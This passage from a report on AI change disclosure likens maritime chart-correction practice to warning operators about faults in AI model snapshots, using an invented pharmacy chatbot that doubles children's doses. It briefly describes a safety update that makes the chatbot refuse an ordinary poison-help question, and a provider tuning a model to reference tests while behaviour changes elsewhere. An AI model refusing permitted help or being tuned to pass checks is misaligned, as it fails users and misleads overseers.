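One candidate is the *host*, the company whose computers run the model. A pharmacy can often buy access either from the model's developer or from a cloud company. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found in *Silent Updates* that the retirement dates for these two routes can differ by months. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's cloud service, AWS Bedrock, listed it until 10 September, 143 days later.

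Suppose one pharmacy reached the model through Anthropic and another through Bedrock. A general notice that the model retired on 20 April would be correct only for the first. If a researcher found a hazard in June, only the second pharmacy would still need to know. A developer that had stopped serving the model might see little reason to investigate.

The gap was wider for command-r-03-2024. Cohere retired the model from its own service in September 2025, 338 days before Bedrock's retirement date. Abraham and Bucknall found no public notice reconciling the two dates.

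Hosts can also change what the model does. Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service lacks, so the same OpenAI model can refuse a question on one and answer it on the other. Some hosts store a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory and computing power, a technique called quantization that can affect the answers. Of seven hosts, only Together AI disclosed these settings for each model. An error rate measured on the developer's service may therefore be wrong for another host.

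A *product surface*, such as a chatbot or the interface that programmers use, could also be a district. None of the seven developers that ran both disclosed which dated snapshot its chatbot used. Only Mistral included chatbot updates in its change log for programmers. If a journalist found a dangerous answer in one of the other chatbots, an operator using the same developer's interface for programmers could not look up whether its own product had the same fault.

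A fault can affect particular sectors or languages across many hosts and surfaces. The hypothetical fault with pounds matters to pharmacies and children's clinics in the United States, but hardly at all in France, where parents give weights in kilograms. Another fault might appear only when languages mix. The English word "once" is also the Spanish word for eleven, so a model could turn an instruction to take a tablet once a day into a dangerous instruction to take eleven.

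The smallest district would be one operator's system. The pharmacy chooses which drug leaflets the chatbot can search. If an employee replaces one with an outdated copy, the provider cannot know, so the pharmacy would have to warn its staff. The fault would not concern anyone else.

These districts overlap, so a single pharmacy could belong to five of them. The Coast Guard's new map is therefore a better model for AI than its old district boundaries. The provider could label each notice by host, surface, sector and language, and operators could choose which labels to receive. But a notice labeled "pharmacy" would not reach the operator of a fitness app that advises on painkillers, so notices about serious hazards should go to every operator using the snapshot.

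Someone also has to be responsible for each notice. Under the IHO's drafts, a hydrographic office that learns of a danger on another country's chart must pass the information on quickly. It may issue a preliminary notice to its own mariners, but it needs the other country's agreement before giving instructions for permanently correcting the chart. Where a country has no hydrographic office, another country's office can act as the primary charting authority.

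A cloud host could follow the same practice. It would warn its own customers of a fault in the model and send the evidence to the developer, which would correct the system card. After the developer retired the model from its own service, the host would take over issuing notices until it retired the model too. No published proposal appears to assign these duties.

### Passengers who can still come to harm

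A ship's passengers rely on the crew to read Notices to Mariners, and could not change the ship's course if they read the notices themselves. Similarly, the pharmacy's customers don't know which model answers them and cannot change its instructions, so sending them notice 17/26 would be pointless. The pharmacy should instead convert pounds to kilograms before the question reaches the model.

Sometimes the customer has to act. If the pharmacy couldn't convert the weights, it would need to ask plainly in the chat window: "Give your child's weight in kilograms, or ask our pharmacist." The request is closer to a safety announcement to passengers than to a chart correction. It should appear when someone asks about a dose, since few people will remember a message they saw when they opened the website.

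Notices to Mariners protect future voyages, but an AI notice may also have to reach people who relied on past answers. A passenger who has left a ship safely is no longer at risk from an uncharted rock, whereas a parent who received a wrong dose on Monday may still be using it on Thursday. The pharmacy would have to search its records for affected conversations and contact those customers where it could. To do that, it needs to know when the fault began, so the provider should include this in the notice if it can.

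Some users, like a ship's crew, need to receive the notices themselves. Ferrario and Hatherley describe a hypothetical registrar, a hospital doctor in training, who uses an AI system to decide whether stroke patients should move to a specialist centre. Four days after an update changes the system's behaviour for elderly people, the registrar wrongly keeps a patient under observation. The provider can show that the system still met its requirements, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when the system arrived, but neither can show that the registrar knew about the change. The hospital must pass the notice on in such a case, because the registrar decides how much weight to give the system's recommendation.

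### Two proposals for setting the threshold

Ferrario and Hatherley propose a numerical test for when to disclose an update. The provider first chooses the properties that matter for a system's intended use, such as accuracy, robustness or the effectiveness of human oversight, and decides how to measure them. A rule then sorts the results at any given time into a few levels of trustworthiness. In a toy example that uses only accuracy, the levels divide at 0.68 and 0.9. A fall from 0.95 to 0.91 leaves the system at the top level, but a fall to 0.89 takes it down a level and calls for a stronger response, such as reassessment or a return to the old version.

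The disclosure rule concerns changes within a level. The provider calculates a distance, Δ, between the results at deployment and those after the update, for example by adding up the absolute differences. It discloses the update if

Δ(*m*(*t*₀), *m*(*tᵢ*)) > ε

where *t*₀ is the time of deployment, *tᵢ* the time of the update, and ε a threshold for that particular use. If an update falls below the threshold, the provider remains responsible for that decision, which others can review later.

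Their main example is the stroke system. Eight months after it enters use, the hospitals' scanners receive new software, and the provider retrains the model on recent cases to compensate. Overall performance improves slightly. But the system now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients, and its recommendations in borderline cases switch more readily between treatment on site and transfer. Some of what doctors have learned from experience about when to trust the system no longer applies.

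Ferrario and Hatherley would put a short banner on the doctor's screen saying that recommendations for patients over 75 may differ. One tap would show which recommendations had changed and in which direction. Hospital managers would receive a structured summary, and auditors a full record.

The example also shows a weakness in the rule. If the provider measured only overall performance, Δ would be tiny and there would be no banner. The rule catches this change only if somebody has already chosen to measure transfer recommendations among the elderly. Charting average depths would be the equivalent mistake at sea. According to an IHO draft, surveys made for other purposes may record an area's mean depth, which gives a good picture of the sea floor but can filter out the pinnacles that sink ships.

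Measuring every update against the original deployment causes a further problem. Suppose the system recommends transfer for 30 per cent of elderly patients at deployment, and ε is 6 percentage points:

| Update | Share recommended for transfer | Notice, measured from deployment | Notice, measured from the last notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | No (4 points) | No (4 points) |
| 2 | 38% | Yes (8 points) | Yes (8 points) |
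| 3 | 39% | Yes (9 points) | No (1 point) |
| 4 | 31% | No (1 point) | Yes (7 points) |

If change is measured from deployment, the third update triggers a notice about a change that doctors would hardly see. The fourth triggers none, although doctors who had grown used to 39 per cent would see a sharp fall. Measuring from the last notice avoids both errors and still catches gradual change. Hydrographic offices already do this, writing each correction for a chart to which the navigator has applied all the earlier ones.

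Abraham and Bucknall propose three kinds of trigger, each with its own consequence:

- **Capability.** The model's score on a set of benchmarks shifts beyond a threshold, its refusals change significantly on a fixed set of safety questions, or it gains a dangerous ability that it lacked before. The provider must evaluate it again in full.
- **Drift.** The model's answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move beyond a threshold. The change might be in their meaning, or in how reliably they follow a required format. The provider must update its documentation.
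- **Component.** The provider alters something around the model, such as its hidden instructions, safety filters, search system or access to tools. It must log the change publicly within a fixed period.

They leave the thresholds open. They also acknowledge that a provider could tune its model to the reference questions while the model's behaviour changed elsewhere, and suggest rotating the questions or letting qualified outsiders use private ones.

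The proposals differ mainly in what a provider must know before it discloses anything. Ferrario and Hatherley require a measured effect. The component trigger only requires the provider to know that it changed something, which is useful when nobody has thought of the right test. IHO's criteria use both methods. A depth must change by a certain amount to get a notice, but a moved buoy normally gets one however short the distance.

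### Three changes put to the test

An update can change which questions a chatbot refuses to answer. For example, a parent asks a pharmacy's chatbot how many paracetamol tablets are dangerous for a toddler who may have swallowed some. The old version gave the phone number of a poison centre. After an update intended to prevent self-harm, the chatbot replies only that it cannot discuss overdoses.

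Suppose 20 of the 1,000 questions in the provider's safety test concern accidental poisoning. Refusals among those 20 rise from 2 to 18, and nothing else changes. Refusals of poisoning questions go from 10 to 90 per cent, but the overall refusal rate rises by only 1.6 percentage points. A provider that looked only at the total could miss the change under both the capability trigger and Ferrario and Hatherley's rule. The component trigger would still apply if the provider made the change by editing a filter, but not if it retrained the model, because the trigger's list covers only the parts around the model.

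A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question. If the provider adds an instruction to keep answers under 100 words, the chatbot may omit warnings about drug interactions to save space. The component trigger requires the provider to log the edit whether or not anyone foresaw this problem. Ferrario and Hatherley's rule requires disclosure only if the provider measures something like the share of answers that include the necessary warnings.

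The component trigger would also apply if the provider corrected a spelling mistake in the prompt. Such a small change can go in a public log, which operators can search when something goes wrong, but it should not trigger an alert that interrupts them. If the edit affected only the provider's own chatbot, operators using the programmers' interface would not need an alert. If the pharmacy edited its own instructions, it would be responsible for testing the result and telling its staff.

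Suppose an update raises a model's accuracy on 10,000 medicine questions from 91 to 92 per cent, a net gain of 100 right answers. The update might have corrected 100 errors and introduced none, or corrected 600 and introduced 500. Under either proposal, the gain could count as too small for a notice if it were judged by the overall score, even though the pharmacy would have 500 new errors to find in the second case. The drift trigger is more likely to catch that case because it compares individual answers.

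After updating a model, the provider should count the questions that the old version answered correctly and the new one gets wrong. If the new errors are scattered and minor, a log entry is enough. If 200 of the new errors concern one blood thinner, operators need a notice, even if the model has improved overall.

A workable rule would combine parts of both proposals with the IHO's criteria. The provider would log every change to the model or the components around it. It would also test each important use separately and issue a notice when the results had changed too much since the last notice, or when new errors clustered in a dangerous subject. This combination is the report's own suggestion, and nobody appears to have tried it.

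### When a notice arrives and nobody remembers it

Aviation shows what can happen when a system issues too many notices. Pilots receive notices called NOTAMs about closed runways, broken lights and other temporary conditions. Shortly before midnight on 7 July 2017, Air Canada flight 759 approached San Francisco with 140 people aboard and clearance to land on runway 28R. The parallel runway, 28L, was closed and dark. The crew mistook 28R for 28L and lined up with the taxiway on the other side of 28R, where four airliners were waiting to depart. The plane descended to about 60 feet before it climbed away.

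The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reported in *Taxiway Overflight, Air Canada Flight 759* (2018) that the crew had received the closure notice twice, in their paperwork before departure and in a message during the flight. It was on page 8 of 27 in the paperwork. The first officer could not recall reading it. The captain said he had seen it, but his actions during the approach suggested that he had forgotten it. The NTSB blamed the crew's ineffective review of the notices and listed the airline's presentation of them as a contributing factor.

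The pilots' tiredness also contributed, as did their failure to tune the radio aid that would have helped them line up with the runway. One near-accident cannot show how many notices are too many, but it does show that a correct notice can reach the right people in time and still fail. Delivery records alone would not have revealed that failure.

The NTSB recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the US system, have human-factors experts review how pilots receive such information and publish guidance on organising and prioritising it. In January 2023 a failure of the NOTAM system led the FAA to halt departures across the United States for about an hour and a half. Congress then passed the NOTAM Improvement Act, which created a task force to consider the system's reliability and how to present notices so that pilots remember the important information. Reform took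 years, and the FAA began introducing a replacement system in September 2025. Better technology makes notices easier to sort and filter, but someone still has to decide which ones a pilot should see first.

An AI provider would have to make the same decision. If the notice about pounds were item 31 in a monthly list of software changes, the provider could prove it had disclosed the hazard, but the pharmacy might still give a child twice the right dose. Ordinary changes should go in a log separate from hazard notices. A notice should begin with the affected use and the action required, followed by the technical details.

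Providers could also test their notices on the people who use them. For example, they could show pharmacists several formats and check the next day who remembered to convert the weights. Ferrario and Hatherley leave tests of this kind, comparing ways of presenting updates in high-stakes settings, to future work.

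## Correction record cards: recording a notice and acting on it

A ship can carry hundreds of charts but need only a few for its current voyage. Its crew does not have time to correct every chart every week, but cannot ignore notices for the charts not in use, because the ship may be ordered into those waters next month. The US Navy therefore kept a card for each chart, on which sailors listed every correction the chart needed, whether or not anyone had made it yet.

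### Charging the cards

Integrated Publishing's *Chart Card Maintenance*, a page from a Navy training manual with examples from 1993, describes the routine. The quartermaster, the sailor who looks after the charts, first compares the new weekly notice with the charts in use and the "ready charts", which cover the area where the ship is operating. The quartermaster then "charges" the cards by writing the notice's number and year, such as 4/93, on the card of every chart aboard that the notice affects. Next, the quartermaster corrects the ready charts and those in use. The others stay in their drawers uncorrected, and their cards show which notices have yet to be applied. Finally, the quartermaster destroys cancelled charts together with their cards, and makes cards for new charts.

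The US notice lists corrections in order of chart number and repeats a correction for each chart it affects, as Integrated Publishing's *Notice to Mariners* explains. The quartermaster can therefore record them on the cards quickly, working down the list without plotting anything.

When the ship receives orders for other waters, the quartermaster takes out the charts for that area and makes the corrections listed on their cards. Integrated Publishing's *Chart Correction System* allows the crew to leave corrections until then, but forbids navigating with an uncorrected chart. By then, a card may list 12 notices. In an example from Integrated Publishing's *Summary of Corrections*, the cumulative volume contains 10 of the 12 corrections, so the quartermaster has to find only two of the weekly notices. Some charts never need correcting because a new edition replaces them before they are used.

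The Australian Hydrographic Office's *Chart and Publication Maintenance Handbook Part 2 Chart Correction Log* (2025) is a modern version of the card. An officer enters each new notice number in red beside the affected chart's entry and changes it to black after making the correction. Red ink is only for the log, because red marks on a chart would be invisible under the red lamps that ships use at night. If the ship has two copies of a chart, each copy gets its own line. The navigation officer spot-checks charts every month, and the master does so every quarter. The crew must write "Not for Navigation" on any chart that they keep only for reference and do not correct.

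### Why the number goes on last

The navigator also writes the notice's number on the chart itself, in the bottom left corner. The Australian Hydrographic Office's *Chart and Publication Maintenance Handbook* (2025) says to do this "on completion of correction". The order matters because the next person to use the chart will treat the number as proof that the correction has been made.

Suppose an officer has to move a buoy on the invented chart 9001 to apply notice 1120/26. The officer writes 1120 in the corner, is interrupted, and forgets the buoy. When notice 1875/26 arrives, its previous-update entry is 1120/26, which matches the number in the corner, so the check for missing notices doesn't reveal that the buoy is still in its old place. If the officer had moved the buoy first and forgotten the number, somebody would later look up notice 1120, see that the buoy was already in its new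 position, and add the number, which would take a few minutes.

Officers using the Australian log check that the notice numbers on the chart match those in the log. This catches corrections that nobody made, but not a number that someone wrote on the chart before making the correction. To find that error, someone has to check the chart for the correction itself, such as a change to a buoy.

A notice can therefore be in any of four states:

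| State | Evidence at sea | Evidence for notice 17/26 at the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | The office's publication or e-mail record | The provider's delivery record |
| Received | A date in the ship's log | A date in the pharmacy's records |
| Recorded | The number on the chart's card | The number beside each affected chatbot |
| Applied | The correction on the chart, with the number in the corner | A change to the chatbot, and tests showing that it works |

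Each step can fail without anyone noticing. The Australian office's free service e-mails mariners only the notices for charts they have listed. If a crew buys a new chart and forgets to list it, they receive no notices for it, and the office's records show no failed delivery. At the pharmacy, a notice might go to the inbox of an employee who has left.

Recording a notice without applying it is normal for a chart in a drawer but dangerous for one on the bridge. A provider can usually prove only that it sent a notice, and an operator could automate the next two steps. Someone looking at a screen full of green ticks might then think the pharmacy had dealt with the hazard, when the software had only filed the notice.

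### Aground at Xiamen

The container ship *CMA CGM Libra* ran aground even though it had the relevant notice aboard and a reference to that notice on its chart. The dispute over who should pay ended with the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Alize 1954 and another v Allianz Elementar Versicherungs AG and others* (2021).

In December 2010, UKHO issued preliminary notice 6274(P)/10 about the Chinese port of Xiamen. It warned of "numerous depths less than the charted" in the port and its approaches. It also gave a least depth of 14 metres at low tide in the fairway, the buoyed channel to the open sea. That was deep enough for the ship. The trial judge found that a careful mariner would have concluded from the notice that the fairway was safe and the water outside it was not.

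The ship's second officer prepared the passage plan, which covered the whole route from berth to berth. It consisted of a form and the working chart, on which the intended course stayed inside the fairway. According to the Court of Appeal's *Alize v Allianz* (2020), the chart had a note between two buoys advising the reader to "see" notice 6274(P)/10. Neither the form nor the chart included the notice's warning.

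The ship left the quay at 1.33 a.m. on 18 May 2011, carrying some 6,000 containers. The plan was to keep buoy 14-1 on the ship's right. The master kept it on the left instead, which took the ship west out of the fairway. He briefly turned back towards the channel, then away again, and by 2.35 the ship was aground. The chart gave depths of more than 30 metres in that area. It did not mark the shoal, although one sounding of 1.2 metres may have been part of it. The notice had listed the most significant of the new shallow depths, but none was at that spot, so only its general warning covered the danger.

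Salvage cost about $9.5 million. The shipowners claimed some $13 million from the cargo owners under general average, a rule of maritime law that makes everyone with property at risk share the cost of saving it. Most paid, but about 8 per cent refused, leaving roughly $800,000 in dispute. Those who refused relied on an exception that bars a shipowner from recovering these costs if its own breach of the carriage contract caused the loss.

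The contracts incorporated the Hague Rules, a 1924 convention on carrying goods by sea. The rules require the carrier to use due diligence to make the ship seaworthy before and at the beginning of the voyage, but excuse the carrier if the crew navigates negligently. The owners argued that planning a route was navigation, and that they had done their part by supplying a competent crew, the latest chart and the notice. According to Quadrant Chambers, they said it was enough to keep the notice attached to the working chart or next to it.

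Mr Justice Teare, the trial judge, disagreed. He applied the "prudent owner" test, under which a ship is unseaworthy if a prudent owner who knew of the defect would have had it fixed before sending the ship to sea. He found it "inconceivable" that such an owner would have let the ship leave with that plan. The ship was therefore unseaworthy before it left the quay, and the excuse for negligent navigation didn't apply. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld his decision. It saw no meaningful distinction between failing to correct a chart and failing to mark a warning on it while planning, because both leave the officer with a badly marked chart.

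The judge found the master competent, and the cargo owners' expert did not criticise the company's safety system or audits. The shipowners were still liable because they had entrusted part of the work of making the ship seaworthy to the officers, and had to answer for it if it was done carelessly. The court followed an earlier case in which a repair firm's fitter had not tightened the nuts on some inspection covers. That shipowner was also liable, although nobody could have seen the fault by looking. If the *Libra* had left with a sound plan and the master had then strayed from it, the owners could probably have relied on the excuse.

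Not every defect makes a ship unseaworthy. In a 1982 case, a ship could not get through the Panama Canal because its master had overloaded it. A prudent owner would have corrected the overloading before departure, but it caused only delay and expense, so the ship was still seaworthy. *Alize 1954 and Anor v Allianz Elementar Versicherungs AG and Ors* (Lane, Carroll and Connolly, 2022) overstates the ruling when it says that sailing with a defective plan "will render a vessel unseaworthy", because the court required a defect that endangered the ship's safety.

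### A reference to a warning is not the warning

In the table's terms, notice 6274(P)/10 had been sent and received, and the note on the chart recorded it. But an officer on the bridge at half past two in the morning would have had to stop and find the notice to learn what the danger was. The judge thought a short note on the chart saying "depths less than charted exist outside the fairway" would have been enough. Similarly, under the current Australian handbook, the navigator pencils in a box with the notice's number and brief details, joins it by an arrow to the place affected, and keeps the full text within reach.

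Checks on the company's procedures did not catch the omission. According to the High Court's *Alize 1954 v Allianz Elementar Versicherungs AG and Others* (2019), the last audit before the grounding was in October 2010, two months before UKHO issued the notice. The plan for the ship's previous voyage, in March 2011, probably had the same defect, but nothing went wrong on that voyage, so nobody had a reason to check it.

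The case is weaker evidence that a note would have kept the ship in the fairway. The judge found this more likely than not, which is enough in a civil court. He heard the master's evidence nearly eight years after the grounding and considered much of it a reconstruction rather than a memory. The disputed points included whether the master knew the notice's contents at the time.

The ruling concerns contracts for carrying goods by sea and does not bind AI operators, whose legal duties come from other laws. A pharmacy can still apply the prudent owner test by asking whether a careful pharmacist who knew that the chatbot misread pounds would have let customers use it.

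### The operator's register

An operator could keep the equivalent of a card for each *deployment*, meaning one installed use of a model with its own instructions and tools. The pharmacy's website chatbot would be one deployment. If the pharmacy also ran the chatbot in its phone app, that would be another, because an employee could fix one and forget the other. No published scheme appears to propose a register in this form. Here is an invented entry for the website after notice 17/26:

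| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Deployment | Medicines chatbot on the public website |
| Snapshot | halyard-3-2026-03-02 |
| Prompts | Version 14, dated 2 May 2026 |
| Tools | Search of drug leaflets; branch opening hours |
| Notices received | 11/26, applied 20 April. 17/26, received 12 June, applied 15 June. |
| Tests rerun | 600 dose questions with weights in pounds, including "44 lb", "forty-four pounds" and "3 stone 2". No wrong doses. |
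| Action taken | 12 June: all dose questions sent to a pharmacist. 15 June: new software converts weights to kilograms before the model sees them, and the chatbot answers again. |
| Sign-off | Chief pharmacist, 15 June |

The snapshot, prompts and tools together identify what the pharmacy tested. If any of them changes, the test results no longer apply to the chatbot in use. Even if nothing changes, 600 tests without a failure are still consistent with a true error rate of about 0.5 per cent. Somebody has to decide whether that is good enough, and it should not be the programmer who wrote the conversion software.

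"Applied" needs a different definition from the one used at sea. A navigator steers by the chart, so correcting the chart changes where the ship goes. A chatbot does not consult its system card. If the pharmacy copied notice 17/26 into its own copy of the card and stopped there, the chatbot would go on doubling doses. To apply a hazard notice, the operator has to change the deployment, or how people use it, and then check that the change works. There are five main ways to do this:

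- Restrict a use. The chatbot stops answering questions about doses.
- Change a prompt. The instructions tell the model to convert pounds to kilograms before working out a dose.
- Add a check. Software converts the weight first, or a pharmacist approves each dose.
- Warn users. The chat window asks for the child's weight in kilograms.
- Switch model. The pharmacy moves to a snapshot without the fault.

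Some of these measures are more dependable than others. Changing the prompt needs the most testing, because a model that confuses units may also fail to follow an instruction about them. A warning works only if a worried parent reads it. Restricting the use is the safest measure and can take effect within minutes, which is why the pharmacy in the example did it first. Switching to another snapshot removes this fault but may introduce others, and the pharmacy would have to start again with that snapshot's list of notices.

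Sometimes a notice requires no change. For example, a second chatbot may run on the same snapshot but only give branch opening hours, so it never calculates a dose. Its entry should still list notice 17/26 and explain why no change was necessary. Otherwise, an employee who later lets that chatbot answer medical questions won't know that it has the fault.

The *Libra*'s chart also suggests that a programmer's comment next to the conversion software should state the danger itself, for example "This model can read pounds as kilograms and double a child's dose." If the comment is only "see notice 17/26", a colleague tidying the code a year later could delete the conversion step as unnecessary.

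### Testing before a change goes live

The tests in the register need a pass mark. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, April 2026) proposes a way for operators ("deployers" in the paper) to set one, though the method is meant for model updates rather than hazard notices. A "production contract" lists what the application requires of the model, with measurable limits. A set of test questions, grouped by type of risk, measures each requirement separately. A "compatibility gate" then compares each group's results with the contract and sends the update for review if any group fails.

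Their example is an assistant that writes code for business software. Code that works with a database might have to pass more than 95 per cent of its tests, including every mandatory one. JSON output, which other programs read, would have to be correct every time, and security checks would have to find no violations. A better average could not make up for a failure in one group. For the pharmacy, children's doses could be one group and drug interactions another.

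The researchers tried the method on seven of Anthropic's Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6. They wrote 25 prompts covering login security, data checking and structured output, and ran each three to five times by hand through the public website. Database and login functions stayed fairly stable from model to model, but structured output varied more. Opus 4.5 wrapped its answers in extra data, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 failed tasks that involved processing a list. Sonnet 4 wrote one program in JavaScript instead of Python.

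A database function written by Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next, under the same model name. Chishti and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have made a change that users couldn't see. Chance could also explain the difference, since they found that identical prompts sometimes passed in one run and failed in another. Suppose a function has a constant 10% chance of failing each run. With five runs a day, it would pass every run on the first day and fail at least once on the second about a quarter of the time.

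The researchers call this small trial exploratory. They set the pass marks by intuition, the website did not give each model's exact version, and no live product used the gate. The trial shows that testing by category can expose failures that an average would hide, but it does not show how many incidents the method would prevent.

Such tests would complement notices. The pharmacy might not think to test weights in pounds until it received notice 17/26, but its own tests might catch a fault in how the chatbot formats prescriptions, which the provider had no reason to look for. After each notice, the pharmacy could add a test for the new hazard to its contract, so that any later snapshot would have to pass it.

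A gate can stop an update only if the operator decides when to adopt it. If the provider points an alias at a new snapshot, customers will be using that snapshot before the operator's tests begin. The operator can then only repair the product, fall back on another model or switch the chatbot off.

### Forty deployments, three of them live

Suppose a software company has 40 chatbot deployments for pharmacies and clinics, of which three are live. The other 37 include old pilots, demonstrations and a flu-vaccination assistant that runs only in autumn. All 40 use the same snapshot. The provider issues two hazard notices a month that affect all of them, and each takes three hours to apply and test.

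Applying every notice to all 40 deployments would take 2,880 hours a year. Under the card system, the company records each notice against every deployment but applies it only to the three live ones, which takes 216 hours. At the end of the year, six idle deployments come back into use with 24 notices outstanding on each. Catching up takes another 432 hours, for a total of 648, less than a quarter of the 2,880. The saving could be larger, because the company could test a chatbot once after making all 24 changes.

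The law once gave crews more time to correct their charts. In cases from 1936 and 1943, American courts held ships with uncorrected charts seaworthy because the crews had the notices aboard and could make the corrections before reaching the waters concerned. The UK Supreme Court found these decisions understandable for their time. But crews now have to plan the whole passage before they leave, so they must also correct the paper charts for it by then. The equivalent for the software company is to make its corrections before the first customer uses the chatbot.

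The company also has to be strict about what counts as idle. A ready chart gets its corrections at once, even if nobody is using it that day. A backup chatbot that takes over when the main one fails should also get its notices at once, because there will be no time to apply 24 of them during a breakdown. Last year's flu assistant is not idle either if patients can still find its page through a search engine. An idle deployment should be impossible to reach until somebody has signed off its outstanding notices. That would be a stronger safeguard than marking a chart "Not for Navigation", because a careless officer can ignore the marking.

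Even then, deferral works only if an idle deployment stays unchanged. A chart in a drawer has the same soundings in October as it had in March, so its card lists every published correction it lacks. But the flu assistant might call its model through an alias, which the provider could point at a new snapshot in July. The notices recorded since March may then describe faults that the new model doesn't have, and the register would list none of the new model's own faults.

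Old corrections can also become dangerous. Suppose the company's software converts a child's weight from 44 pounds to kilograms and passes the model only the number 20. The March snapshot treats the number as kilograms and gives the right answer. The July snapshot treats weights from American customers as pounds, so it calculates the dose for a 9-kilogram child and recommends less than half the proper amount.

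Before returning a deployment to service, the company should compare its snapshot, prompts and tools with the register. If they all match, it can apply the outstanding notices and run the tests. If anything differs, it should treat the deployment like a new edition of a chart. It should close the old entry, get the list of notices in force for the new snapshot, and retest everything, including its own earlier fixes. The company can check its prompts and tools by comparing files. For a hosted model, it has only the snapshot's name, and the provider may have changed its filters or hidden instructions without changing the name.

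## What providers disclose and what the law requires

Operators depend on providers to tell them what has changed behind a snapshot's name and which faults other people have found in it. In late 2026 the main channels for this are changelogs, deprecation e-mails, system cards and status pages. Each is mainly meant for something else, and a hazard notice does not fit easily into any of them.

### Where the warning about pounds would go today

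Suppose the provider in the invented notice 17/26 has just confirmed that its model can misread pounds as kilograms. The provider has no system of hazard notices but wants to warn its customers.

A changelog is a public page that lists a provider's changes by date. According to Abraham and Bucknall, most entries concern new models and prices, and far fewer describe changes in how an existing model behaves. The pounds fault would be an odd entry even in a good changelog, because the model made the same mistake in March and nothing has changed since.

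A deprecation e-mail tells customers that the provider will soon retire a model they use. Of the four, it is the closest in form to a marine notice because it identifies the model, gives a date and tells the customer what to do. The provider could also send notice 17/26 by e-mail. It bills customers for each model they use, so it should be able to work out whom to warn.

System cards describe hazards, but usually as the provider understood them at release. A later card can correct an earlier one. For example, xAI's card for Grok 4.1 corrects an error in the company's earlier reporting. But an operator that stayed with the older model would have little reason to open the new model's card. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 has more than 200 pages, and almost nobody would notice if a provider quietly revised one paragraph of a document that long.

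A status page shows whether the service is running. It has some useful features that the other channels lack, such as timed updates and a clear statement that a problem is over. However, it doesn't show whether the model's answers are correct, so a model that responds quickly but gives the wrong dose of a drug is still listed as working normally.

This table compares typical entries in each channel with the fields of notice 17/26. Individual providers differ.

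| Field | Changelog | Deprecation e-mail | System card | Status page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Sometimes | Yes | Usually only the model family | Rarely |
| Layer affected | Rarely | The model | The model and some safeguards | The service |
| Hazard | Rarely | Retirement only | Yes, as known at release | Outages and errors |
| Uses affected | Rarely | No | In part | No |
| Evidence | Rarely | Not needed | Yes | A short account of the incident |
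| Action | Sometimes | Move to another model | Seldom addressed to operators | Usually wait |
| Expiry | No | Retirement date | No | Marked when resolved |
| Previous notice | No | No | Some compare the model with its predecessor | Earlier updates on the same incident |

The last row matters most for finding gaps. Changelog entries have no numbers and don't refer back to each other, so an operator who reads the whole changelog can't tell that an entry is missing, whether the provider deleted it or never wrote it.

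### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard measures how well providers document such changes. It covers nine companies that serve their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts, including Amazon's Bedrock and Microsoft's Azure.

The 29 questions for providers fell into seven groups: version names, changelogs, differences between the chatbot and the programmers' interface, retirement, the link between safety tests and served models, reproducibility, and outside monitoring. A yes-or-no question was worth one point, and a numerical one, such as how many days' notice the provider gives before retiring a model, was worth up to three. The maximum total was 37. Hosts had four questions of their own, and six of the seven hosts scored three out of four.

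One person did all the scoring, using public documents and ordinary access to the providers' interfaces. Each score had to rest on a quoted passage with its source and date, and the evidence came to more than 270 entries. Where current pages were not enough, the researchers used archived copies from up to a year earlier. If every provider scored zero on a question, they looked for a counterexample. A co-author then audited whether the evidence supported the scores but did not independently rescore the providers, so nobody knows how often two raters would have disagreed.

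The mean score was 16.4 points. Meta scored lowest, with 8, and OpenAI highest, with 23. Cohere scored 22, but two questions about chatbots did not apply to it, so it earned a slightly larger share of its available points than OpenAI did.

The total is a poor guide for an operator, since a provider can earn points for long retirement notice while never mentioning a safety change. The individual results are more useful:

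| Practice | Providers |
|---|---|
| Model names in the programmers' interface include a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Public changelog or release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Documentation identifies snapshots that customers can stay on | 5 of 9 |
| Changelog flags changes relevant to safety | 2 of 9 |
| Changelog in a form that software can read | 2 of 9 |
| Public list of the snapshot behind each alias | 2 of 9 |
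| Safety evaluation names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9, in part |
| Outsiders can confirm that the served model is the one evaluated | 0 of 9 |

The paper gives two figures for how many of the nine providers document changes in the behaviour of existing models, four in the text and three in the score printed beside it. On either figure, at least half of the eight providers with a changelog do not document such changes.

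An operator can therefore nearly always find a version name and a page of news, but seldom a warning tied to that version. Seven of the nine providers have no proper feed that the pharmacy's software could use to check the changelog. An employee would have to read the page, or a programmer would have to write a scraper that would break when the provider changed the layout.

### A long safety report with no chart number

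Seven of the nine providers publish numerical safety results, and six compare each version with earlier ones, so the low scores do not mean that providers neglect safety testing. Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, reports how refusal rates and other safety results differ from those of Gemini 3 Pro, which helps operators decide whether to switch.

Providers usually omit the identifier that would connect the results to the model a customer can call. Abraham and Bucknall give the example of GPT-5, for which OpenAI published a 40-page system card with detailed safety scores. The card uses the names gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, whereas a programmer could call the dated snapshot gpt-5-2025-08-07. The card does not state which dated snapshot produced the scores. A survey report on "the Thames chart" would have the same gap if it omitted the chart's number and edition.

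Anthropic earned the only point on that question. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, it has documented model names that always refer to one fixed snapshot, and its card for Opus 4.7 states that the tests used the final released snapshot. But some of the card's results for dangerous capabilities are the highest values from several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. These are sensible worst-case figures, but they don't describe the model that customers use.

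A notice cannot help operators if it doesn't identify a snapshot, or if an operator using an alias cannot look up which snapshot it has. The scores on those points, one and two out of nine, are therefore more damaging to a notice scheme than the zero in the last row of the table. Failures on those points would stop notice 17/26 from working even at an honest company. To pass the last row, a provider would have had to give outsiders a way to confirm from public information that the model, hidden instructions and filters behind an answer match the ones in the evaluation. Notices can help operators without that, provided the operators trust the provider to be honest.

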